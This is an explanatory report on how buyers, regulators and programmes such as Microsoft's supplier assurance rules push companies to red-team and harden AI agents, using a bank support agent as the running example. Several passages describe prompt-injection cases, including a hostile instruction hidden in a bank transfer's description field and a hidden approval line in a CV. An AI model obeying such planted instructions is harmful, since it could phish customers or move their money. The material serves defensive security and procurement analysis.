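# How procurement and governance demands affect company adoption of AI security testing and hardening

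## What are AI security controls, and who can demand them?

An AI security control is a measure that protects an AI system from attack or misuse, or limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Some controls are technical, such as a filter on what users can send to a chatbot or a limit on which records the chatbot can open. Others are activities. The best known is red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find and fix weaknesses. Hardening means changing the system so that known attacks fail or do less harm.

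Organisations often test and harden their AI systems because someone else wants proof that they have before a purchase or launch. This demand can lead to real testing, or to paper compliance, where an organisation meets the requirement in its documents but not in practice. It can also add so much delay, cost and extra work that the project stalls or staff turn to shadow AI, meaning AI tools they use without their organisation's approval.

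### What can go wrong with an AI support agent

Suppose a software company sells an AI support agent to a bank. The agent runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which the company rents from a model developer. The agent answers customers' questions, looks up their transactions, and can use tools to change an address or refund a fee.

One danger is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the instructions to the agent directly or hide them in something the agent will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. This works because a language model only predicts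 the next piece of text from all of its input, with no built-in distinction between its owner's instructions and the material it is processing.

A test on a real bank's assistant resembled the support agent's situation. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how their security firm, Blue41, sent a transfer of €0.02 with a hostile instruction in the description field. When the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, the payment could turn its reply into a convincing phishing attack. The attack required no malware and no access to the victim's phone. Blue41 sells protection for AI agents and is reporting on its own work, but the same route is open wherever an assistant reads text that strangers can write.

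Even without a hidden instruction, the agent may leak data, for example by showing one customer another's balance. Because the agent has tools, an attacker who controls what it reads may also get it to refund money or redirect a new card. David C advises designers to assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

The same dangers top the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a list of risks that hundreds of security specialists compiled, drawing on research into thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection is first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more permissions or autonomy than it needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports this ranking.

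A red team would play the attacker against the support agent. Its members would open dummy accounts, send payments with instructions in the description, ask the agent an ordinary question and record what it does. They would try many wordings, since a model that ignores one may follow another. The name comes from war games such as the one the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts this history and argues that AI red-teaming now concentrates on the model and neglects the system around it. This matters to the bank because the model developer may have attacked its model for months without ever seeing the refund tool or the transaction field.

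Hardening the agent would start with its permissions. It could read only the records of the customer who is logged in, and a member of staff could approve any refund above a set sum. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security*, a guide that relies heavily on the company's own products, covers both measures among seven groups of controls. The others are:

- approval of models before launch
- filtering of inputs and outputs
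- standing safety instructions to the model
- monitoring
- continuous red-teaming, with follow-up tests of each fix

Filters are less reliable than permissions. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an attack, and thinks prompt injection may never be eliminated. If so, no supplier can honestly claim that its agent is immune, and a buyer will learn little from a yes-or-no question about protection.

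### The sale, gate by gate

An approval gate is a point where a purchase or launch cannot proceed until someone meets a named requirement. The company selling the support agent will face about six of these gates, though some banks merge or reorder them. Its evidence can be weak or strong. Self-attestation is a supplier's own statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. Independent assurance is confirmation by an outside assessor or certification body. In a live test, someone attacks the product itself.

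The bank's procurement staff run the first stage, supplier registration. Barclays' *Controls Self-Assessment* contains ten questions for prospective suppliers about topics such as confidential information, subcontractors and cloud services. From their answers, suppliers can see which of the bank's controls may apply to them and whether they could produce evidence if Barclays asked. Under TSB's *Responsible Supplier Charter*, suppliers show their compliance through an external qualification scheme for financial services, run by the firm Hellios.

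Next, the bank's supplier-risk team sends a security questionnaire, which the supplier's security or sales staff fill in. The answers are self-attestation, but the supplier can attach independent assurance. One common attachment is a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a service company's controls over security and related matters. Another is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A supplier can hold both even if no one has tested this particular agent by attacking it.

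The bank's security team then reviews the product. Barclays' *Supplier Control Obligation (SCO) Information and Cyber Security (ICS)* (2024) shows what such a team can ask for. The supplier must hire an independent, qualified firm at least once a year to run a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on the IT infrastructure and web applications behind the service. The clause does not mention AI. A supplier could arguably satisfy it with a test that never gives the agent a hostile instruction, although the bank could argue that the requirement to follow "Best Industry Practice" calls for more.

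The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks, also wants them to check the evidence behind certificates. Its *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), which takes effect on 18 March 2027, applies its stricter expectations only to "material" arrangements, broadly those whose failure could threaten the bank's soundness. The PRA expects banks to treat services that receive confidential data as material, so a support agent that reads customers' transactions would probably qualify. For material outsourcing, a bank should not assume that a certificate is sufficient evidence on its own. It should check that the certificate covers the systems it cares about and that the auditor tested whether the controls work.

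At the contract stage, the bank's lawyers and procurement staff turn these requests into terms. For material outsourcing, the PRA expects the bank to secure access to the results of the supplier's penetration tests and the right to audit on site. The contract should also state whether the supplier must carry insurance. Subcontractors that perform a material part of the service should grant equivalent access and audit rights. A term that a supplier must impose on its subcontractors is called a flow-down, and in the example this one could reach the model developer. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* adds requests specific to AI, such as summaries of how the supplier validated its model and a right to inspect how it tests and updates its tools. Suppliers typically refuse to disclose proprietary algorithms, and the article suggests that a bank can accept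 this if it gets assurance that the AI operates safely. The PRA also warns that the bank must use its audit rights when appropriate, not just negotiate them.

After the contract is signed, the agent still needs the bank's own approval to launch. Security, risk and legal staff usually take part in this decision, along with the manager who wants the product. *Lloyds Expands Responsible AI Expertise as It Advances Its AI Journey* (Financial IT, 2026) reports that Lloyds Banking Group takes every AI initiative through a defined review, from first concept to monitoring after launch. A live test is most useful at this stage because the agent is now connected to the bank's own data and tools. Earlier tests of a demonstration version could not have found a flaw in those connections.

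Renewal is the last checkpoint, and the bank's contract manager and security team share responsibility for it. Barclays may inspect a supplier at least once a year, and suppliers that host systems for it should send their latest security assessment annually. Suppliers must also tell Barclays about significant changes to the IT behind their services. For the support agent, the obvious candidate is a new underlying model, which can undo earlier hardening without visibly changing the product. The two sides would do well to settle in the contract whether swapping the model counts as significant.

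### Where the demands come from

Demand for AI security controls comes from four sources. The first is business customers, such as the bank in the example. The second is governments buying AI for their own use. Public bodies buy through gates similar to the bank's, and a Bank of England (2025) supply contract, for instance, has separate schedules for acceptance, change control and security. The third is an organisation's own governance, such as the bank's launch approval. The supplier may also have a review board that must approve the agent before anyone tries to sell it. The fourth is insurers, who can ask about testing before they offer terms when either company seeks cover against cyber-attacks or faulty AI.

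A demand from one of these sources can lead to a demand from another. If a bank requires a supplier to carry insurance, the insurer will ask the supplier its own questions. The bank's review board may also refuse to approve a launch until procurement has obtained a test report. The supplier may then produce one report for several audiences, which makes it hard to tell later whose demand led to the test.

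### Contract terms and legal duties

A demand in a contract binds only the parties that signed it. The supplier can negotiate the term or decline the sale. If it signs and then breaks the term, the buyer can seek a remedy such as damages or termination, and outsiders may never hear of it. A legal duty applies whether or not the supplier agreed to it, and a regulator or court enforces it.

In banking, much of the legal duty falls on the bank, which passes it on by contract. The PRA lists its main powers over outsourced services and marks which ones apply directly to suppliers. It can directly order a supplier to hand over information relevant to the stability of the UK financial system, but its rule on access to a supplier's premises binds only the bank, which must take reasonable steps to make the supplier allow access. All the listed powers concern information, access and cooperation, and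 none requires a supplier to red-team its product. If a supplier of material outsourcing will not accept the terms a bank needs, the bank should tell the PRA.

Regulatory guidance explains how to meet existing duties but doesn't create new ones. Jersey's financial regulator, the JFSC, says in its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026) that the document creates no new requirements and helps firms apply existing ones. Similarly, when a parliamentarian asked about the need for standardised or independent testing of the general-purpose AI models that financial firms use, a UK minister pointed to firms' existing duty to manage technology risks, in a reply dated 1 June 2026 and reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A British bank that insists on a red-team report is therefore probably applying a general duty in its own way, and another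 bank may ask for less.

### Five levels of adoption

A company that says it has adopted AI security testing may mean several things. A five-level scale distinguishes them, illustrated here with the company that sells the support agent.

| Level | What is true of the company | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has a policy | A document tells staff to test AI systems before launch | Whether anyone has run a test |
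| 2. Has tested one system once | A red team attacked the support agent before its first sale | The state of other products and later versions |
| 3. Tests most systems | Most of its AI products have had a red-team test | Whether the results still hold |
| 4. Retests after changes | A new model, tool or data source triggers a new test | Whether anyone acts on the results |
| 5. Fixes what it finds | Engineers harden the agent and repeat the attack that worked | Whether the testers tried the attacks that matter |

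Suppose a survey asks whether organisations red-team their AI, and 70 of 100 say yes. Those 70 could all test every release, or they could each have run a single exercise two years ago. Each level of adoption also costs a different amount and falls to different people. A compliance officer can write a policy in a week, while retesting is a recurring expense and fixing the findings takes engineers away from other work. The person who answers the survey may know that the policy exists but not how many findings the engineers have closed.

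Companies also don't always move through the levels in order. A start-up with one product may constantly test and repair it without writing a policy, and a survey about policies would classify that start-up as behind.

Level five is the hardest to measure because "fixed" has no single meaning. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" unless someone tracks the findings, acts on them and verifies the fixes, but they accept that an organisation need not address every risk its testers identify. Barclays requires suppliers that host systems for it to close critical vulnerabilities within 15 days (30 at most), high ones within 60 and medium ones within 180, with no deadline for low ones. A supplier that wants to leave a serious weakness unfixed needs the bank's written agreement. Such deadlines are hard to apply to prompt injection. If some risk always remains, as David C argues,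 the supplier cannot close the finding as it would a missing software patch. It can show that attacks now succeed less often or reach less data, and the bank must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

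## Why would a buyer's demand work where the risk of attack does not?

The company that sells the support agent could test and harden it without waiting for the bank to ask, and so prevent some attacks and the losses they cause. But the company would bear only part of those losses, and that part may be smaller than the cost of testing. A demand from the bank adds another reason to test, because the company may lose the sale if it refuses. Economists worked out most of this argument long before anyone sold AI agents. Sociologists also explained why the same demand may produce only documents.

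### Who bears the loss

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that insecurity is caused at least as much by bad incentives as by technical failings. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore reviewed the research that followed and found that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers from the failure.

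Anderson and Moore's main example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally avoid refunds by insisting that their machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that their staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. This compares only two countries, and other differences between them may have contributed.

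The support agent's supplier is in a similar position to the British banks. If a hidden instruction makes the agent refund money to a thief, the bank using the agent or its customer loses the money. The supplier loses some engineers' time, some reputation and perhaps the contract renewal.

Even that share is hard to estimate. Moore and Anderson (2011) point out that most parties in information security have an incentive to exaggerate harm, so a manager has good reason to discount a testing firm's warnings. A customer's request is easier to act on because it comes with a contract value and a deadline.

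### Buyers cannot see security

Suppliers would need less pressure to improve security if buyers paid more for secure products. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the market for used cars to explain why buyers may not.

In Anderson and Moore's simple version, a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. If buyers offer the average, $1,500, no owner of a good car will sell, so only lemons remain and the price falls towards $1,000.

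Akerlof's own model has a more extreme result, in which no cars are sold even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or lower, so the average quality on sale is *p*/2 and the average car is worth ¾*p* to a buyer. Nobody will pay *p* for that, and the same problem arises at every price.

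The market for AI products has not collapsed in this way, probably because buyers can judge much of what they pay for, such as speed and features. The argument applies to what they cannot judge. A supplier that hardens its agent may make buyers slightly more confident in AI agents generally, but its competitors share that benefit. Akerlof makes this point about any market where buyers judge each product by the average quality on the market.

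The seller of a used car usually knows its condition, but Anderson and Moore note that in many cases even a software vendor does not know how secure its product is. A supplier that has never attacked its own agent has no private knowledge to reveal, so a demand for evidence has to make it test the agent first.

Akerlof lists several institutions that help buyers in such markets. Guarantees put the risk on the seller, brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less, and licences certify skill. The nearest equivalent to a guarantee would be a contract that makes the supplier liable for successful attacks. If nobody can eliminate prompt injection, as the National Cyber Security Centre's blog post suggests, suppliers will probably resist unlimited liability for it. Buyers who cannot get a guarantee can still ask for evidence.

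### When evidence is informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, shows when a buyer can learn from this kind of evidence. His buyers are employers who can observe an applicant's education but not their productivity. Education distinguishes more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the more productive can get it with less effort or money. Otherwise, all applicants would choose the same amount of education.

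In his example, weak workers are worth 1 to an employer and good workers are worth 2. A level of education *y* costs a weak worker *y* and a good worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

- A weak worker does without education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** must be above 1.
- A good worker gets the education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** must be below 2.

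Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If the requirement is below 1, everyone meets it and the employer learns nothing. Raising it within the range from 1 to 2 makes good workers do more to meet it without giving the employer any new information.

A security questionnaire fails Spence's condition if a careless supplier can write "yes" as easily as a careful one. A red-team report showing few serious weaknesses comes closer to meeting it, because the careful supplier may get one at the first attempt, while the careless one has to repair its product and pay for another test. This works only if the buyer reads the findings, since a letter confirming that a test took place costs both suppliers about the same. Schooling makes nobody more productive in Spence's example, but a test can lead to repairs, so demanding one may improve security even when it does not help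 the buyer choose.

The employers in Spence's model also learn from how each recruit performs and adjust the wages they offer for a given level of education. But a bank may go years without an attack on its support agent, or fail to notice one, and so never discover that it trusted the wrong evidence.

Certified companies can even be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Anderson and Moore report a study by the economist Benjamin Edelman in which about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor. Dubious companies had more reason to buy the certificate. The study looked at websites some twenty years ago, so it isn't evidence about AI certificates, but a certifier that sells to anyone who pays could have the same problem today.

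### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that testing and hardening the support agent costs its supplier $150,000 a year and reduces the supplier's own expected losses by $40,000. Without demand from buyers, the supplier would lose $110,000 by testing, so it does not test. If testing would also save the bank and its customers $200,000, the total benefit of $240,000 would exceed the cost, but the supplier has no reason to count the $200,000 saved by others.

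Now suppose the supplier is competing for business worth $4 million in margin (revenue minus the cost of serving the customer). If proof of testing raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, that proof is worth $200,000, which makes testing worthwhile. But if a $15,000 policy document would impress buyers just as much, the supplier could get the same benefit without testing.

| Supplier's choice | Cost | Own losses avoided | Expected gain in sales | Net result |
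|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tests, and buyers don't care | $150,000 | $40,000 | $0 | −$110,000 |
| Tests, and gains 5 points | $150,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | +$90,000 |
| Buys the document, and gains 5 points | $15,000 | $0 | $200,000 | +$185,000 |

The supplier buys the document. To change its mind, buyers have to favour tested suppliers over documented ones, and it is possible to calculate by how much. Let *t* be the increase in the chance of winning that comes from testing, and *d* the increase that comes from the document. The supplier prefers testing if

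$4,000,000 × *t* + $40,000 − $150,000 > $4,000,000 × *d* − $15,000

which simplifies to

*t* − *d* > $95,000 / $4,000,000 = 2.375 percentage points.

If the document is worth 5 points, testing has to be worth more than 7.375. For testing to be better than doing nothing, *t* must also exceed 2.75 points ($110,000 / $4 million).

A stricter demand does not necessarily lead suppliers to test. Suppose the bank turns its preference into an approval gate, so that a supplier with no evidence has no chance and one with acceptable evidence has a 20% chance. Passing the gate is now worth $800,000, and every serious supplier will try. But if the document is enough to pass, it is still $95,000 cheaper overall than testing, so the gate makes suppliers produce evidence without affecting which kind they choose.

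Buyers can also narrow the gap by making the supplier liable for more of the damage. Each additional $40,000 of expected loss that testing would prevent lowers the threshold by one point. Or they can accept only a more expensive certificate. If it costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.25 points, but a supplier that still chooses the certificate has then spent $100,000 without testing anything.

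The example leaves out that a false statement to a customer may lead to a lawsuit, which makes the document riskier than it looks here. One test report may also satisfy several customers, in which case the margin at stake is the total across all of them.

### Why organisations adopt what powerful partners require

The manager in the example compares costs and picks the cheapest option, but sociologists have argued that organisations often adopt practices without comparing costs. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; a reprint of a 1983 paper) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from the organisations they depend on and from wider society. Mimetic pressure leads them to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members bring the same training and standards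 to every employer.

Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* describes research on WNET, a New York television station that relied on government funding. The Reagan administration had slashed that funding, and the station felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. A supplier that gets most of its revenue from three banks may feel similar pressure from the banks' security teams, and may adopt whatever they recommend without working out whether each control pays for itself.

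Later research has more consistently supported the idea that companies copy each other than the idea that they respond to coercion. A supplier may therefore start red-teaming because its competitors do, and a new test isn't necessarily the result of a customer's demand.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain what may happen after adoption. Organisations gain legitimacy and resources from having the structures that others expect, whether or not those structures work. One of their examples is the "No Smoking" sign, which protects a company against charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Because outside expectations often conflict with efficient work, organisations tend to leave a gap between their formal structure and their daily activities. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Institutionalized organizations*, also includes the proposition that such organisations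 try to minimise inspection by both their own managers and outsiders.

Suppose the support agent's supplier promises the bank a new red-team test after every model change, but its engineers are under pressure to release changes each week. The engineers skip the tests, and the promise stays in the policy. This is paper compliance, but nobody has to be lying, because the sales staff who send the bank the policy may believe that the engineers follow it.

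This is the main practical difference from the economic account. A larger reward for tested suppliers should influence a manager who knowingly chose the cheap document. It may have less effect on a company that already thinks it tests, and in that case the bank would have to check the engineers' records. Meyer and Rowan do not expect the gap everywhere. When customers can easily evaluate an organisation's output, they gain considerable inspection rights, and the organisation's success often depends on its efficiency.

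### What practitioners said from 2020 to 2023

Three studies show how companies treated attacks on machine learning when few customers asked about such attacks. The studies mostly concern systems that classify or predict, such as fraud detectors. The typical attacks were poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and evasion (altering an input so that the model gets it wrong).

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. All 28 said that the security of AI systems mattered to their business. When asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, three said yes, 22 said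 no, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. (The paper's introduction gives a different count, saying that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools.) Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

Some respondents also expected someone else to deal with the risk of attack. Ten of the organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. The paper describes red-teaming as already standard for critical security applications and required for selling software to US governments, but almost unexplored for machine learning. This difference fits the idea that buyers' demands matter, but it could also exist because ordinary software had been under attack for much longer.

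For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, who were unpaid and recruited mainly by direct message. Only 17.2% thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, while 49.6% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. About 17% had seen someone get round an AI system, but only five people described something the researchers could classify as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five doubted that the incident was deliberate.

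The survey also contains the best evidence that the risk of attack does influence companies. Respondents reported more protective measures if their organisation had already experienced an incident, if they thought an attack likely, or if it had more experience with AI. Company size made no significant difference. Risk therefore seems to matter to organisations that take it seriously, though few did at the time. But an organisation with more protection may notice more incidents, and the list of measures included "documentation", so a higher count does not necessarily mean more testing. The analysis also did not cover the effect of customers' demands.

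Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) come closest to addressing demand in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without any mention of security. Only one had implemented any defence against attacks on their models, only one had proactively evaluated a model for weaknesses to such attacks, and none monitored for them. One participant said, "There is no time nor energy to develop security defenses." Participants blamed short deadlines, expensive experts, defences that make models less accurate and a lack of clear responsibility.

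The same participants did find time for what clients required. They prioritized security certifications that the business needed, and one had obtained some "to convince the big clients that you are really data privacy oriented". This supports both halves of the argument, since the demand worked and it produced a certificate. But it is one person's remark, and the interviews were not designed to measure how common such cases were. The researchers also knew of no certification covering attacks on machine learning, so a client could not have required one.

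These studies may slightly understate how much protection companies have. In 15 earlier interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), eight interviewees mentioned a defence specific to machine learning, but they often treated it as part of normal development rather than as security. A question about "security" could miss such measures.

Since then, companies have begun deploying language-model agents that read strangers' text and use tools, and attacks on them no longer look futuristic. The $40,000 of avoidable loss in the worked example has probably grown for many suppliers, and some of them may now test without being asked. Buyers can also request certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in December 2023, a few months after Mink and colleagues published their interviews, although a management certificate only partly fills the gap they described. The old percentages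 describe that period and should not be taken as current adoption rates.

### When a buyer's demand should fail

**The buyer is too small.** A customer worth $400,000 in margin would have to favour tested suppliers by 23.75 percentage points to have the same effect as a $4 million customer who favours them by 2.375 points. Small buyers could make up for this by all asking for the same evidence, so that the supplier can use one test for many sales. If each asks for different evidence, the supplier's costs rise along with its rewards.

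**The buyer has few alternatives.** Proof of testing helps a supplier win a contract only if the buyer might otherwise choose someone else. A bank can probably find another company that sells support agents, but replacing the developer of the underlying model may be much harder, especially if the agent works well with only one or two models. A flow-down clause could therefore fail when the supplier has to impose it on the model developer, a much larger company.

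**The buyer doesn't bear the loss either.** Anderson and Moore point out that hospital directors and insurers buy medical records systems, and that their interests in cost control and research do not align well with patients' interest in privacy. A bank that can leave its customers to pay for fraud has a similarly weak reason to examine a supplier's evidence. Its procurement staff may still ask for a report because their own rules require one on file.

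**The buyer cannot judge the evidence.** If a buyer cannot tell a thorough red-team report from a superficial one, *t* and *d* are equal and the seller will choose the cheaper report, however large the contract. This problem seems most serious for AI, because prompt injection tests have no pass mark and a weak tester will find fewer flaws than a good one, which can make the product look safer. A buyer could test its reviewers fairly cheaply by giving them a few reports of known quality, with the testers' names removed, and checking whether they rank the reports correctly.

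## What do companies require of their AI suppliers?

Most supply contracts are private, but Microsoft publishes its supplier requirements and what it accepts as proof of meeting them. Since March 2026, Microsoft has required every company that provides it with an AI system, even if the company only runs someone else's system, to have an outside body confirm that the company meets Microsoft's AI requirements. The same revision of the rules dropped the requirement to red-team the system.

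### How Microsoft's gate works

Microsoft's supplier programme is called Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA). Suppliers must meet a list of data protection requirements, which covers AI in Section K. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) explains how they must prove that they comply.

Suppose the company behind the support agent wants to sell it to Microsoft. The company first fills in a profile of the work, including what data it will handle, where it will handle them and whether the work involves AI, and the answers determine what it must do. Every supplier attests each year that it meets the requirements that apply to it. A supplier of AI systems must also attest that it meets Section K and provide independent assurance, either by hiring an assessor to check it against Section K or by submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

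A supplier's status becomes Green once it has finished its tasks. Microsoft's purchasing tools check for Green status, and for approvals that match the work, before allowing an engagement to proceed. According to the programme's web page, Microsoft's *SSPA*, new suppliers cannot start work until their status is Green. Existing suppliers have 90 days to finish new tasks, and the programme's staff have no authority to extend the deadline for self-attestation. A supplier that misses the deadline turns Red. It then cannot receive new purchase orders for work covered by the programme, and it risks losing its account in Microsoft's payment system.

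Red status applies to the supplier's whole account. If a company that already sells translation services to Microsoft adds an AI product, it keeps its existing approvals while it works on the new tasks. But if it misses the deadline, it can lose new translation orders too. In the previous section's worked example, the supplier weighed the cost of testing against the margin on the business it hoped to win. Here it has to consider everything it sells to Microsoft, which gives it a much stronger reason to comply than the AI product alone would.

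Suppliers fill in their own profiles, so a supplier that doesn't mention its AI will not receive Section K. Microsoft limits this weakness by letting its business groups buy only work that matches a supplier's approvals, but that check depends on the employee placing the order knowing that the product contains AI.

### How the rules changed from 2024 to 2026

Section K first appeared in version 10 of the requirements, which took effect on 23 September 2024. Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024) counts 18 requirements in it. Schellman is an audit firm that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, so it gains when buyers ask for the certificate. It reported that a supplier could normally choose between the certificate and an assessment, but that Microsoft required the certificate for "sensitive uses" of AI. Microsoft (2024) defined these as cases where foreseeable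 use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's later examples included credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis.

| | Version 10 (September 2024) | Version 11 (April 2025) | Version 12 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers that need independent assurance | Depended on the supplier's profile | Those that publish an AI system | Those that publish or deploy one |
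| Proof for sensitive uses | Certificate only | Certificate only | Certificate or assessment |
| Red-teaming | Required | Required | Not required |

A publisher develops, owns or controls the AI system, while a deployer configures, hosts or runs one that may come from someone else. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025), a supplier that only used Microsoft's Copilot or another company's AI could usually answer "no" to the question about AI. Version 12 covers many of these suppliers if they build that AI into the service they provide. It also makes compliance easier to prove. In version 11, a supplier that relied on certificates alone needed three of them, for security, privacy and AI, and one that hired an assessor for Section K had to choose from Microsoft's preferred list. Now the AI certificate is enough for Section K, and Schellman's *Microsoft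 DPR v12* (2026) notes that suppliers no longer have to use a preferred assessor.

Only one rule in Section K of version 10 required anyone to attack the AI: "Supplier must have Red Teaming of AI Systems." Suppliers also had to address vulnerabilities before deployment. As evidence, Microsoft asked for documentation that red-teaming processes were in place and that the supplier had dealt with the vulnerabilities. The rule was weak. Microsoft did not specify who should attack the system, how often, with which attacks, or what success rate was acceptable, so a supplier could probably have complied with a written procedure and the record of one internal exercise.

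Microsoft's guide does not explain why the company removed the red-teaming requirement. Sefchick (2026), in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, interprets the change as a move from a single test towards "broader operational accountability". Sefchick works for SC&H, which sells SSPA assessments. Schellman describes the revision as mostly a consolidation of overlapping rules, but it lists red-teaming among the removed requirements and does not identify another requirement that absorbed it.

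The widening to deployers may be one explanation. A company that rents a model cannot retrain it, and may need the developer's permission to attack it. That would be a reason to limit the test to the parts the deployer controls, such as the tools and permissions around the model. Much of the danger in the support agent comes from those parts. Microsoft's own guide to securing AI also recommends continuous red-teaming.

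### What Section K asks for now

The current Section K, which Microsoft (2026) published in March, contains 13 requirements. Their titles in Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) include risk assessment, monitoring and incident response, but none mentions red-teaming or adversarial testing.

Two of Microsoft's requirements come close. The supplier must carry out a risk assessment that considers security weaknesses, and keep evidence of it, which should include testing and monitoring as the system evolves. It must also document its defences against well-known AI risks, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own rules), data poisoning, and prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions). Microsoft's examples do not include instructions hidden in material the AI reads, which is how Blue41 attacked Bunq's assistant.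 The list is only illustrative, so a careful supplier would cover that attack too.

The table sorts some of the requirements by the least that would answer them.

| Requirement | Least that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Someone is responsible for the AI system's compliance | A policy |
| There is a plan for AI incidents, including how long it takes to roll the system back or turn features off | A policy with time estimates |
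| The supplier has signed Microsoft's AI contract terms | A document |
| The supplier has assessed risks, including security weaknesses | A document, with some record of testing |
| The supplier has defences against jailbreaks, data poisoning and prompt extraction | A document describing them |
| The system is accurate and performs well | Test results from ordinary use |
| Red-teaming (until version 12) | A document describing a process and its fixes |

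Microsoft therefore wants evidence of how accurate the AI is, along with acceptable error rates for each intended use, but only a description of how it resists attack. For the support agent, the supplier might report that 97% of the agent's answers about transactions were correct and that the agent filters hostile instructions, but not how often the filter fails.

Microsoft does require technical tests in Section J, which covers ordinary security: monthly vulnerability scans, a yearly network security assessment, and some form of code scanning by suppliers that develop software for Microsoft. Suppliers can schedule these tests because automated tools run them and list known flaws. Red-teaming has no equally settled method, which may make it harder to turn into a requirement that thousands of suppliers can follow.

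Section K can still reduce harm. If an attacker takes over the support agent, a supplier that can turn off refunds within minutes will lose less than one that has to work out how. Suppliers must also log failures and reported misuse, keep third-party AI components up to date, and tell Microsoft when a system's functionality changes. But they don't have to retest the system after a change, which is required for level four on the five-level scale in the first section.

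### What an assessor checks

Under the SSPA template, an assessor validates the supplier's self-attestation. For each requirement the supplier has marked "compliant", the assessor gathers the evidence Microsoft lists beside it. If that evidence is a document, the assessor can validate the claim without interacting with the AI system.

The template allows four answers: compliant, in conflict with local law, in conflict with the contract, or not applicable. It omits "non-compliant" because the supplier must correct any failure before submitting the assessment. This gives suppliers a strong reason to fix problems, but a supplier that initially failed half the requirements will submit the same "compliant" answers as one that passed at once, although the assessor should record any discrepancies in the remarks.

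In Spence's model, identical certificates can still be informative if weaker suppliers have to spend much more to get one. That could be true of a requirement such as encrypting every laptop, but it is less likely for most of Section K, where a failing supplier can often pass by writing the missing document.

Microsoft wants assessors with enough technical training to judge compliance, and accepts members of accounting bodies, qualified ISO auditors and people with certifications from privacy or security organisations. It does not ask for experience of attacking AI systems. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. As a safeguard, assessors agree to give Microsoft their internal testing records on request, and Microsoft can order an extra assessment after an incident. Since version 12, a supplier's status may also turn Red if it fails to provide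 evidence when asked, though Sefchick writes that this already happened in practice before then.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, describes it as a framework for developing, deploying and using AI responsibly. Schellman's comparison with version 10 of Section K gives a fair idea of its contents. It found clauses on:

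- assigning responsibility for AI
- making staff aware of the AI policy
- assessing and treating risks
- assessing the effects of AI on people and society
- monitoring systems in operation
- managing suppliers

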